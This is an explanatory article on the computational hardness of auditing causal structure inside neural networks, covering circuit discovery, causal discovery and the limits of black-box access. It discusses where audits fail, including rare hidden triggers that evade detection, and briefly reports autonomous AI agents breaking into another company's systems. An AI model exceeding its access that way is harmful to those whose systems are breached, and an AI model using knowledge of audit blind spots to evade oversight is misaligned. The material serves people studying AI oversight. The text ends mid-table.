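# Computational hardness limits on auditing the causal structure inside large AI systems

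## What is being audited, and what does it mean for an audit to be hard?

An AI audit checks whether a model has some property that matters, such as treating two groups of people alike or deceiving its users. Many audits examine only the model's behaviour. An audit of causal structure also looks for the internal parts that produce it. Most of its techniques come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the computations inside trained neural networks. The results about its limits come from two older subjects. Causal inference is the study of which conclusions about causes a given body of evidence supports. Computational complexity theory is the study of how the work needed to answer a question grows with the size of the question.

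Developers have practical reasons to examine a model's internals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a worry at the AI company Anthropic that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models improve. Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and an auditor can find unwritten steps only in the model's internals.

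### A trained network as a causal model

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights fixed during training, adds the products and applies a simple function to the total. The result is called the neuron's activation.

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that fixes its value from the values of its direct causes. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a causal graph. Researchers have to infer the causal graph of an economy or a brain from data, but they can read a neural network's graph directly from the network. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) treats every component as a node and every connection as an edge, with the weights determining the rules.

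*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. It is a network of three neurons that takes two positive numbers, x1 and x2. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

- Y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- Y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- Y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- Output = ½ (Y1 + Y2 + Y3)

The output is always the larger of the two inputs, because it equals half their sum plus half the gap between them. Y3 carries the sum, and either Y1 or Y2 carries the gap.

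An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves every other rule in place, so that the change runs downstream. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero. Patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different input. Here is one of each, on the input (5, 3):

| Run | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 | Output |
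|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (5, 3), no intervention | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Input (1, 7), no intervention | 0 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Input (5, 3), Y1 ablated to zero | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Input (5, 3), Y2 patched from (1, 7) | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The ablation lowers the output from 5 to 4, so Y1 matters on this input. How much it matters depends on the value the auditor substitutes for it. Some researchers use a component's average activation instead of zero. Y1 averages 1 over the two inputs in the table, and with that value the output is 4.5.

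The patch produces an output of 8, which is larger than any of the four numbers that went in. It makes Y1 and Y2 both positive, which never happens on a real input, so the network is in a state it cannot reach by itself. Auditors can do the same to a large model, where it is much harder to notice.

### What an auditor may want to know

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list among the field's aims monitoring models for signs of dangerous behaviour, editing their mechanisms and predicting what they will do in new situations. Aims as broad as these have no definite difficulty. A complexity result applies to a precisely worded question, and a small change of wording can move a question from easy to hopeless. Six kinds of question come up again and again in audits, and the three-neuron network has a version of each:

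- Finding the parts behind a behaviour. Which neurons does the network need in order to output 5 on (5, 3)?
- Proving an explanation. Is the output the larger input for every pair of numbers?
- Estimating a frequency. If pairs arrive at random from some known source, how often will the output exceed 100?
- Predicting an intervention. What would fixing Y3 at zero do to the output, for someone who cannot or may not try it?
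- Naming the high-level variables. Geiger and colleagues show that a single yes-or-no variable, "x1 is at least x2", can take the place of the neurons, with an output rule that picks x1 or x2 accordingly. Does a simplification like that exist for a given network, and is it the only one?
- Ruling out a hidden fault. Is there any input on which the network goes wrong?

One such input is (−1, −3), where the same weights give 1 although the larger number is −1. The example is only meant for positive numbers. An auditor who tested only positive pairs, even a million of them, would never see the fault.

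Interpretability researchers use the word circuit for a subset of a network's components, with their connections, that is supposed to produce a behaviour. A circuit is faithful if it gives the same output as the whole model. The circuit made of Y1 and Y3, with Y2 ablated to zero, outputs 5 on (5, 3), as the full network does, but on (1, 7) it outputs 4 where the full network outputs 7. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call a circuit local if it works on a finite set of known inputs and global if it works on all possible inputs. The circuit of Y1 and Y3 is therefore locally faithful on (5, 3) but not globally faithful. Experiments on large models nearly always measure faithfulness on a list of inputs, but the claims people want to draw from them are often global.

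### What an auditor can see

All the interventions above need access to the network's internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and examine outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities the model assigns to words. White-box access is full access to the system, including its activations and its gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small internal changes.

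Sources differ slightly on what white-box access includes. Charnock and colleagues include the right to fine-tune a model (to train it further). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes custom fine-tuning as "outside-the-box" access, along with training data, source code, logs and internal documents. For questions about causal structure, the core of white-box access is having the weights and being able to read and change any activation.

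Outside auditors seldom get that. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, third parties often have only black-box access, and only at the developer's discretion. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Auditors may also have little time. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe a more serious case in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved.

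### Why trying everything fails

An auditor with full access and plenty of time can test components one at a time. Patching needs a separate run of the network for each component, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes, so 300 components take 300 runs.

Testing components one at a time is not enough, because components interact. If two components can each do the same job, ablating either one alone changes nothing, and an auditor who stops there will conclude that neither matters. The obvious way to be sure of finding the smallest set that produces a behaviour is to test every set. Each component is either in or out, so three components have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 subsets, and three hundred have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. A machine that tested a billion billion subsets every second would need more than 10^64 years to test them all.

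Restricting the search to small circuits helps only if the circuits are very small. A fast computer could check all of the about 20 billion ways to choose 5 components out of 300, but there are more than 10^41 ways to choose 30.

Having astronomically many candidates means that checking them one by one is slow, but it doesn't prove that the problem is hard. There are also astronomically many routes between two towns, and a phone finds the shortest in an instant. To show that an audit is hard, we have to rule out every fast method, which requires complexity theory.

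### Easy, hard and harder

Complexity theorists call a method fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast method. For example, deciding whether the determinant of a table of whole numbers is zero is in P, because the elimination procedure taught in school can be used to solve it. A method can be fast in this sense and still be impractical, since n³ steps for a model with 70 billion weights would be over 10^32. But the work grows much more slowly than it does for a method that takes 2^n steps. Doubling the size of the input quadruples n², while adding a single component doubles 2^n.

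NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. The usual example is breaking a large number into its prime factors. Nobody knows a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer, but anyone can check an answer by multiplying. Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. Theorists call such a group a clique. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows a way to find the list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

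Researchers can show that a problem is hard without examining every possible method by using a reduction, a fast translation of another problem into it. Suppose someone wants to find a clique, a group of k people who are all friends with each other, among n people. They can draw a new network that links two people exactly when they are *not* friends. No link in the new network joins two members of the clique, so every link touches at least one of the other n − k people. Those people form a vertex cover, a set that touches every link. The old network has a clique of size k exactly when the new one has a vertex cover of size n − k. A fast method for finding vertex covers would therefore give a fast method for finding cliques, so vertex cover is at least as hard as clique.

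A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. NP-complete problems include clique, vertex cover, colouring a map with three colours, and satisfiability, which is the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. These problems all reduce to one another, so a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. Fortnow puts the number of such problems in the tens of thousands.

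Some problems appear to be harder than any in NP because even a correct solution is hard to check. For example, an engineer might want to lock 40 of the 80 switches on a control panel so that the alarm stays silent whatever an operator does with the other 40. Checking one proposed locking means testing 2^40 settings of the unlocked switches, about a trillion, unless there is a shortcut. Problems of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-p"), and the hardest of them are called Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Finding a small globally faithful circuit is a problem of this form. Checking a given locking is a problem in coNP, the counterpart of NP in which "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, have short proofs. One setting that triggers the alarm proves that the locking fails, but a proof that no such setting exists may be long.

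Counting solutions is another step up in difficulty. Suppose a manager has a table of ones and zeros showing which of n workers can do which of n jobs. Finding one way to give everybody a suitable job is in P. Counting all the ways means computing the table's permanent, which is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this is complete for #P ("sharp-P"), the class of problems that count the solutions of an NP problem. Every problem in NP and in Σ₂ᵖ reduces to counting problems of this kind. #P is relevant to auditing because finding the exact frequency of a behaviour requires counting the inputs that produce it.

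So far, hardness has been measured only against total size. An auditor may accept a method whose running time grows quickly with one quantity, provided that quantity stays small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if any faster-than-polynomial growth in running time depends only on one chosen quantity, called the parameter. Vertex cover is an example, with the size k of the cover as the parameter. The search picks a link that is not yet covered. One of its two ends has to be in the cover, so the search tries each in turn and repeats the process. Each branch stops after at most k choices, so there are at most 2^k branches. For a cover of 10 people, that is at most 1,024 branches, whether the network has a thousand members or a billion.

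Clique has no known method like this. It is W[1]-hard in the size of the clique, so theorists believe no such method exists. Trying every group of 10 among 1,000 people means checking about 2.6 × 10^23 groups. Translating the problem into vertex cover does not help, because a clique of 10 becomes a cover of 990, and the search would have 2^990 branches. Two problems can therefore both be NP-complete but differ greatly in how hard they are in practice. An auditor needs to know which quantity is small in the system being audited.

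One may also settle for an answer that is nearly right. For vertex cover, repeatedly picking an uncovered link and adding both its ends gives a cover at most twice as large as the smallest one. But clique is inapproximable, so unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a clique even one hundredth as large as the largest one. An inapproximability theorem excludes a particular kind of guarantee and may leave others open. Adolfi and colleagues considered five kinds in their work on circuits, including one that allows a method to fail on a small share of cases.

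### What the hardness results assume

Any claim that an NP-hard problem has no fast method depends on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on December 3, 2026 that the question was still open. Fortnow, who has studied it for decades, is confident that P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime, whether from people or machines. Conclusions drawn from W[1]-hardness depend on a similar conjecture, that some problems in W[1] are not fixed-parameter tractable. It is also a conjecture that Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP.

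In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published computer-checked proofs, found by AI systems, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. The proofs show that no procedure built only from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n × n matrix in a number of steps bounded by a power of n. This limit on a counting problem does not depend on any unproven conjecture. But it does not cover programs that manipulate the individual digits of numbers, and whether those can solve #P problems quickly is still unknown.

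If P ≠ NP, an NP-hardness theorem rules out an audit method that is exact and fast on every instance, including the worst case, which is the hardest instance of each size. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not directly show how hard typical instances are, or how hard it is to audit the networks that training produces. Fortnow notes that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P ≠ NP is compatible with software that works well on the problems people care about. Programs for satisfiability already do well on many practical instances.

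### Three obstacles that people confuse

When an audit fails to explain a model, "it's too complex" can mean at least three things, and they call for different responses.

An audit can be hard because the evidence does not determine the answer. Suppose a second network outputs ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2). It has two neurons instead of three, and for positive inputs it also returns the larger number. An auditor with black-box access who tries only positive pairs cannot tell which network is being tested, even with unlimited computing power. In causal inference terms, the structure is not identifiable from that evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a realistic version. Suppose the activations in one layer of a language model predict whether it will refuse a request. That layer may cause the refusal, or something in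 an earlier layer may cause both the activations and the refusal. More observations of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases, so the auditor needs a different kind of evidence or an extra assumption. For example, an intervention on the layer can show whether changing it changes refusals, though not that the layer is the only mechanism.

An audit can be hard because the answer, though fixed, takes too much computation to find. A network's weights determine the size of the smallest circuit that reproduces a given output, but an auditor who has all the weights may still be unable to compute that size. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) challenge the common expectation that artificial networks will be easy to reverse-engineer because researchers can observe and perturb every part of them. Complete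 access shows what each part does on a given run, but it does not by itself shorten a search through 10^90 combinations. Of the obstacles to auditing, complexity theory addresses only this one. The ways around it are to ask a weaker question, rely on some parameter being small, accept an approximation or exploit special structure in the network.

An audit can also be hard because the answer is available but too large for anyone to understand. Geiger and colleagues point out that, in a sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since its weights determine everything it does. A model with 70 billion weights therefore comes with a complete and correct causal explanation, but reading it aloud at one number per second would take about 2,200 years and wouldn't help a listener understand the model. People want a short description they can follow. Asking for one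 brings back the other difficulties, because somebody has to search for it, and several may fit the network equally well.

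## Is learning a causal graph still hard when the wiring is known?

Structure learning, also called causal discovery, means working out from data which variables cause which. Scientists use it on systems whose wiring they cannot see, such as genes that regulate one another. A central version of the task is known to be NP-hard, but this does not by itself settle the prospects for auditing a neural network, because an auditor who holds the weights can already see the wiring.

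### What observations reveal about a graph

*A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which smoking causes lung cancer and cancer causes a cloudy X-ray. Smoking and cloudy X-rays are then correlated, but among people who all have cancer, knowing who smokes does not help predict whose X-ray is cloudy. In statistical terms, the X-ray is independent of smoking given cancer. The reversed chain, from X-ray to cancer to smoking, implies the same independence, so no amount of observation can tell the two chains apart.

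Two separate causes of cancer produce a different pattern. They are independent in the whole population, but among cancer patients the absence of one makes the other more likely. This pattern shows that both arrows point to cancer. Observation therefore narrows the possibilities to a set of graphs, called an equivalence class, that may differ in the direction of some arrows.

Even that usually requires an assumption called faithfulness, which says that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. Kitson and colleagues give a small counterexample in which one variable influences another, but the probabilities happen to balance so that the two look independent.

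The number of candidate graphs grows very fast with the number of variables, but that doesn't prove the search is hard. If the arrows can't form loops, there are 25 graphs on three variables, 543 on four and about 784 billion on eight.

### Why the simplest graph is hard to find

*Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Meek and Heckerman, 2012) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether some loop-free graph with at most d parameters can represent a given distribution exactly. The parameters are the probabilities needed to describe how each variable depends on its parents (its direct causes), and a graph with fewer parameters counts as simpler. A yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no parents needs four parameters, and one with three needs eight. Given enough data, most scoring methods used in practice favour the simplest graph that represents the distribution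 exactly.

The theorem assumes that the learner has the distribution itself, as if from unlimited data. The learner may also have an oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions instantly. One such oracle determines whether any two variables are independent given any others, another gives the probability of any setting of a few variables, and a third measures how much information one variable carries about another. The problem is NP-hard with any of these oracles, even if each variable may have at most k parents, for any k of 3 or more.

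The proof is a reduction from a problem called feedback arc set. Given a map of one-way streets, the task is to close as few as possible so that nobody can drive in a circle. This is NP-complete even if no more than three streets meet at any junction. Chickering and colleagues turn each junction into a variable and each street into a small gadget of seven observed variables and one hidden one. The hidden variable influences two of the observed ones, C and F, which therefore stay dependent whatever else the learner takes into account. Any graph that leaves out the hidden variable needs an arrow between C and F, and there are two ways to draw it:

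- With the arrow from C to F, the two variables need 16 parameters, and a path of arrows runs through the gadget from one junction to the next.
- With the arrow from F to C, they need 18 parameters, and the gadget has no such path.

A causal graph may not contain a loop, so every circle of streets must include at least one 18-parameter gadget. The simplest graph has as few of these gadgets as possible, and they mark the smallest set of streets to close. For three streets in a triangle, the formula in the proof gives 656 parameters with one street closed. A graph with 654 would have to leave all three open, which would create a loop. A fast method for finding the simplest graph would therefore also solve feedback arc set quickly.

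The oracles don't help because, in these constructed cases, an ordinary computer can already answer the same questions quickly. The hard part is fitting many local choices together without making a loop.

### Exceptions to the theorem

Chickering and colleagues describe two cases in which learning is fast. In the first, some graph over the observed variables matches every independence and dependence in the distribution, and the learner knows that no variable in the graph has more than a fixed number of parents. In the second, the learner knows an ordering of the variables that puts causes before effects, and the distribution matches some graph, which may include hidden variables. They thought these assumptions were unlikely to hold in most real applications.

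*Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard* (Claassen, Mooij and Heskes, 2013) avoids the hardness in another way, by allowing answers to include a double-headed arrow between two variables that share a hidden cause. In the gadget, a double-headed arrow between C and F needs only 12 parameters and creates no path, so the learner can use it everywhere, and we can no longer read from the answer which streets to close. If each variable has at most k neighbours, counting both causes and effects, the paper's algorithm needs on the order of N^(2(k+2)) independence tests for N variables.

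This bound is polynomial for any fixed k, but with 100 variables and at most 3 neighbours each, it still allows 100^10, or 10^20, tests. At a million tests per second, they would take about three million years. Claassen and colleagues call the bound "unfeasible for large N", though they report that typical performance is vastly better. The largest factor in the bound, N^(2k), usually shrinks to about 2^(2k), which is 64 combinations here instead of 10^12. If there are no hidden causes, an older method called PC needs on the order of N^(k+2) tests. In this example that is 10^10 tests, which would take under three hours at the same rate.

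*On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) shows that the difficulty depends on s, the size of the largest group of variables that are all connected to one another by arrows whose direction cannot be determined from observation. Any method based on independence tests needs at least 2^s − s − 1 of them in the worst case, which is about a billion for a group of 30. But if the learner knows the variables' causal order, one test per pair is enough, or 4,950 tests for 100 variables. Each test checks whether the two variables are still dependent given everything else that comes before the later one.

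Methods that guarantee the best possible graph remain slow. In *Exact Graph Learning via Integer Programming*, Kook and Mogensen (2026) search for the graph that disagrees least with a full set of independence tests. Their program reached its ten-minute time limit with more than about nine variables.

### How many experiments are enough?

Interventions remove much of the remaining ambiguity. When an experimenter randomises a variable, its usual causes no longer influence it, so any variable that still varies with it must be a direct or indirect effect of it. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (*N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, 2004) proved that N − 1 experiments are enough to determine the causal relations among N > 2 variables if each experiment randomises at most one variable. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results does not reduce the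 number needed in the worst case.

Randomising many variables at once takes far fewer experiments. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012) showed that for N variables, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are always enough and sometimes necessary. Suppose eight variables are numbered from 000 to 111 in binary. The first experiment randomises those whose first digit is 1, and the next two do the same for the second and third digits. Any two variables differ in some digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and leaves the other alone. If the one left alone responds, the arrow runs to it from the randomised one. If it doesn't, either the arrow runs the other way or there is none, and a fourth experiment, which only observes the variables, decides between these. For 100 variables, seven experiments are enough, compared with 99 when randomising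 one variable at a time.

These theorems give the number of experiments needed, not the amount of computation or data. They assume that each experiment reveals every independence perfectly and that there is no feedback, biased sampling or hidden common causes. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N single-variable experiments would be enough even with hidden causes. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (Hou, Park and Li, 2026) proves a result close to this, allowing both hidden causes and biased sampling. Intervening on every observed variable is then sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, to identify a graph that summarises the relations among the observed variables. The paper's method needs at most 2.5 N² statistical tests.

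| What the learner has | Worst-case tests | For 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, possible hidden causes, at most 3 neighbours each (Claassen and colleagues) | about N^(2(k+2)) | 10^20 |
| Observations, no hidden causes, at most 3 neighbours each (PC) | about N^(k+2) | 10^10 |
| Interventions on every variable, possible hidden causes (Hou and colleagues) | 2.5 N² | 25,000 |
| A known ordering, no hidden causes (Franquesa Monés and colleagues) | N(N − 1)/2 | 4,950 |

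### What the auditor of a network already has

An auditor with white-box access is better off than any learner in the table. The order of the layers gives the causal ordering, and the weights show which neuron feeds which. The auditor can measure every neuron, so there are no hidden variables of the kind the NP-hardness proof relies on. Each intervention takes one run of the model and can be repeated exactly. At the level of neurons, the hardness of structure learning disappears because the graph is already known.

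An auditor who ignored the wiring and relied on independence tests could get the graph wrong. In the three-neuron network that computes the larger of two numbers, the inputs x1 and x2 determine every other value. Y1 therefore cannot vary once x1 and x2 are given, which makes it trivially independent of the output. The one-test-per-pair method would leave out the arrow between Y1 and the output, even though ablating Y1 on the input (5, 3) changes the output from 5 to 4. Neural networks of this kind are deterministic, so they violate the faithfulness assumption behind most of the bounds above.

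A complete wiring diagram still doesn't say which connections matter for a particular behaviour, so finding a small circuit remains a separate problem.

### Hardness returns with black-box access

Without the weights, an auditor has to infer the network from its outputs, and no finite list of test inputs is enough to identify every network. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves this with three ReLU neurons whose combined output is max(ε − |x − c|, 0), which is a bump of width 2ε centered on c and is zero everywhere else. With c = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the auditor can't distinguish this network from one that always outputs zero without testing an input between 0.49 and 0.51. A narrow enough bump fits between any two test inputs, however close they are.

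Learning a network can be hard even when the result only has to be nearly right on average. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) considered a learner who may choose any inputs and see the exact outputs. An efficient method exists for networks with one hidden layer. But above some fixed number of layers, no efficient method can approximate every ReLU network to within a small constant error, if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds. This is because such networks can compute pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key, which here is built into the weights. Recovering the weights is at least as hard as predicting the outputs, since anyone who had the weights could compute them.

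Ordinary trained networks can be hard to recover too, not just the unusual ones built to hide a key. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) examines an attack that was supposed to recover all of a network's weights with a manageable number of queries. In small image classifiers, some neurons were active on practically every input. Making them switch off could take a number of queries exponential in the network's depth, and failing to do so caused errors in recovering deeper layers. Strong restrictions on the network can make the task tractable. The method in *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) learns input-convex polynomial networks from queries in polynomial time, but only if the number of layers is fixed.

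### Hardness returns when the variables are not neurons

Individual neurons are often poor units of explanation, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore study the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's activations using only a few features at a time from a large learned set. For GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, one such set has 32,768 features at each layer, compared with the model's own 768 activations.

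The weights don't list the causal arrows between features. Features are still ordered by layer, but there are over a billion possible arrows between one layer's features and the next's, too many to test each with a separate intervention. The graph can also have hidden causes again, because an autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly and whatever it leaves out can influence later features. For more abstract variables, such as "the model believes the user is lying", the auditor also has the separate problem of defining them.

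CircuitLasso, a method from Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, uses the part of the auditor's advantage that survives. It runs the model on many prompts, records the activations and tries to predict each component as a weighted sum of components in earlier layers. If H is the table of recorded activations and A the table of weights to be found, it minimises

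‖H − AᵀH‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is a penalty equal to a chosen number λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights in A. This penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, and those that remain are the arrows of the circuit.

In ordinary structure learning, the costly part of such a calculation is making sure that the arrows form no loop. Here the ordering does it for free. CircuitLasso fixes every weight from a later layer to an earlier one at zero, and the problem splits into separate regressions, one for each layer. With L layers of d components each, there are d²L(L − 1)/2 possible arrows. For M prompts and a permitted error of ε in the minimisation, the cost grows as

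M × L(L − 1) × d² / (2√ε)

For the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, that means about 39 million possible arrows between activations. Nothing in the formula is exponential.

### How well does the regression do?

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 small transformers with known circuits, comparing it with EAP and EAP-ig, which use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. Counting both missing and spurious connections, CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors per circuit, compared with 2.98 for EAP-ig and 3.61 for EAP. It took 16 seconds per case, while EAP-ig took 49 and EAP took 34. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso was slightly more accurate than all three, averaging 2.84 errors, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear version.

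The regression is about as accurate as its rivals and two to three times faster, but none of the three is very accurate. The results give the number of true arrows for 16 of the cases, 53 in all. CircuitLasso missed about 30 of them, EAP-ig missed 26 and EAP missed 36. These circuits have two to eight arrows each, and a method that always returned an empty graph would average 3.3 errors per circuit, compared with 2.3 for CircuitLasso. The comparison also leaves out the slower method of performing each intervention.

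CircuitLasso's speed advantage was larger on a task with autoencoder features, where the aim was to find the features that a job classifier was wrongly using as clues to gender. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and SHIFT, a patching method, took 908. Their accuracy was similar after the researchers removed those features and retrained the classifier.

CircuitLasso observes activations without changing them, so it can mistake correlation for causation. In GPT-2 small, it drew an arrow from a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and suspect that the two kinds of word often occur in the same sentences. Changing the hunger feature and checking whether the "-self" feature responds would test whether the link is causal. Yin and colleagues also warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects,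 since CircuitLasso fits a linear regression to a nonlinear model.

A regression can also miss real arrows. If two components always rise and fall together, the penalty may keep one and drop the other, regardless of which one the model uses. A component that never varies in the data gets no arrow at all. Suppose an auditor tests the three-neuron network only on pairs whose first number is larger. Y2 is then always zero, and no regression on those runs can detect that it affects the output. Ablating Y2 on those pairs would not change the output either, because Y2 is already zero. But setting it to 6 on the input (5, 3) raises the output from 5 to 8. The regression would also miss a part of a large model that stays inactive until a rare trigger appears, unless the prompts happened to include that trigger.

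## How hard is it to find the smallest circuit behind a behaviour?

CircuitLasso, EAP and EAP-ig find circuits quickly, but none of them guarantees that its circuit is the smallest, or even faithful. Adolfi and colleagues investigated whether any fast method could guarantee this. Size matters because the whole network is always a faithful circuit for its own behaviour but explains nothing, so an auditor wants a circuit that leaves out as much as possible.

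The results are about multilayer perceptrons, networks whose neurons form layers, with each layer feeding only the next. A neuron adds a fixed number, called its bias, to its weighted total and then applies the ReLU function. The last neuron turns its total into a yes (1) or a no (0). Leaving a neuron out of a circuit has the same effect as ablating it to zero.

### What an auditor can ask about a circuit

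"Which neurons are responsible?" can mean several things, and Adolfi and colleagues treat each meaning as a separate problem. Most of the problems ask for a set of neurons no larger than some limit:

- A sufficient circuit gives the model's output with every other neuron removed. The smallest one is the shortest description of a behaviour in terms of neurons.
- A necessary circuit is a set of inner neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit. Removing it disables the behaviour even if the network has backup mechanisms, so it would suit an auditor who has to confirm that a dangerous ability is gone.
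- An ablation set changes the output when the auditor removes it from the full network. It shows what the model currently depends on.
- A clamping set changes the output when the auditor holds all its neurons at one chosen value, which could switch a behaviour on or off.
- A patching set makes the model respond to one input as it would to another, when its neurons take their activations from a run on the second input. An auditor could use it to find what separates a request that the model refuses from one that it answers.
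- Robustness is a yes-or-no question: does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given region? An auditor can use it to measure how much redundancy supports a behaviour.

Each question has a local version, about a known input, and a global version, about all possible inputs.

A necessary circuit must meet a stronger requirement than an ablation set. Suppose removing neuron A stops a behaviour, but removing both A and B restores it because B was suppressing a backup. Then A is an ablation set but not a necessary circuit, since the network has a sufficient circuit without A.

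### A clique hidden in a network

To prove that finding the smallest sufficient circuit is hard, Adolfi and colleagues translate the clique problem into it. They start from a list of people, a list of friendships and a number k, and build a network with four layers:

- one input neuron
- a neuron for each person, with bias 0, which the input neuron feeds
- a neuron for each friendship, with bias −1, which the two people involved feed
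- one output neuron, which all the friendship neurons feed

Each of these connections has weight 1. A friendship neuron is active only if both its people are, because 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 but 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A group of k people who are all friends has k(k − 1)/2 friendships, and the output neuron has a bias of −(k(k − 1)/2 − 1). The model outputs 1 if the total is above zero, which happens when at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship neurons are active.

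Suppose four people, numbered 1 to 4, have the friendships 1-2, 1-3, 2-3 and 3-4, and the goal is to find a clique of three. The network has 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 neurons, and the output neuron has a bias of −2. When the input is 1, all four friendship neurons are active, so the output neuron's total is 4 − 2 = 2 and the model outputs 1.

In a circuit of 8 neurons that gives the same output, the input and output neurons take up two places, which leaves six. At least three friendship neurons have to be active, so there is room for only three people, and three friendships among three people form a triangle. People 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, so such a circuit exists.

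If the friendships are instead 12, 23, 34 and 41, they form a square. The network still has 10 neurons and outputs 1. But any three sides of a square touch all four corners, so a circuit with three active friendships needs all four people. That makes 9 neurons, so no circuit of 8 works.

| Friendships | Circuit | Active friendships | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 13, 23, 34 | All 10 neurons | 4 | 2 | 1 |
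| 12, 13, 23, 34 | 8 neurons, without person 4 and friendship 34 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 12, 23, 34, 41 | All 10 neurons | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 12, 23, 34, 41 | 8 neurons, without person 4 and friendship 34 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 12, 23, 34, 41 | 9 neurons, without friendship 34 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The same argument works for any list of friendships. The network has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when some k people are all friends with each other, forming a clique. Finding a clique of 300 people on Facebook then means finding a circuit of 45,152 neurons. Building the network is quick, so a fast way to find the smallest circuit would also be a fast way to find cliques, and P would equal NP.

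One-at-a-time ablation also fails on the network with the triangle, because the network is redundant. Removing any single friendship neuron changes nothing, although every sufficient circuit contains at least three of the four.

### Small circuits in shallow networks are still hard to find

The network in the proof has four layers no matter how many people there are, so the problem is hard even for four-layer networks, and an auditor can't avoid it by sticking to shallow models. For clamping sets, three layers are enough to make the problem hard.

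The network also has only one input and one output, all its non-zero weights are 1, and its biases and the size of the circuit depend only on k. For example, finding a circuit of 57 neurons can be as hard as finding a clique of 10 vertices. Since clique is W[1]-hard in k, finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even when all these quantities are small.

The proof requires a large number of neurons to choose from. If a network has n neurons, an auditor can test all 2^n subsets, which makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable in n. Testing them all is practical for 30 neurons, which have about a billion subsets, but not for a language model.

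### The results for each question

The table gives the main results from Adolfi and colleagues. The last column covers the case where the parameters are the size of the requested set, the network's depth and some of its other features.

| Question | One input | All inputs | Small set, shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
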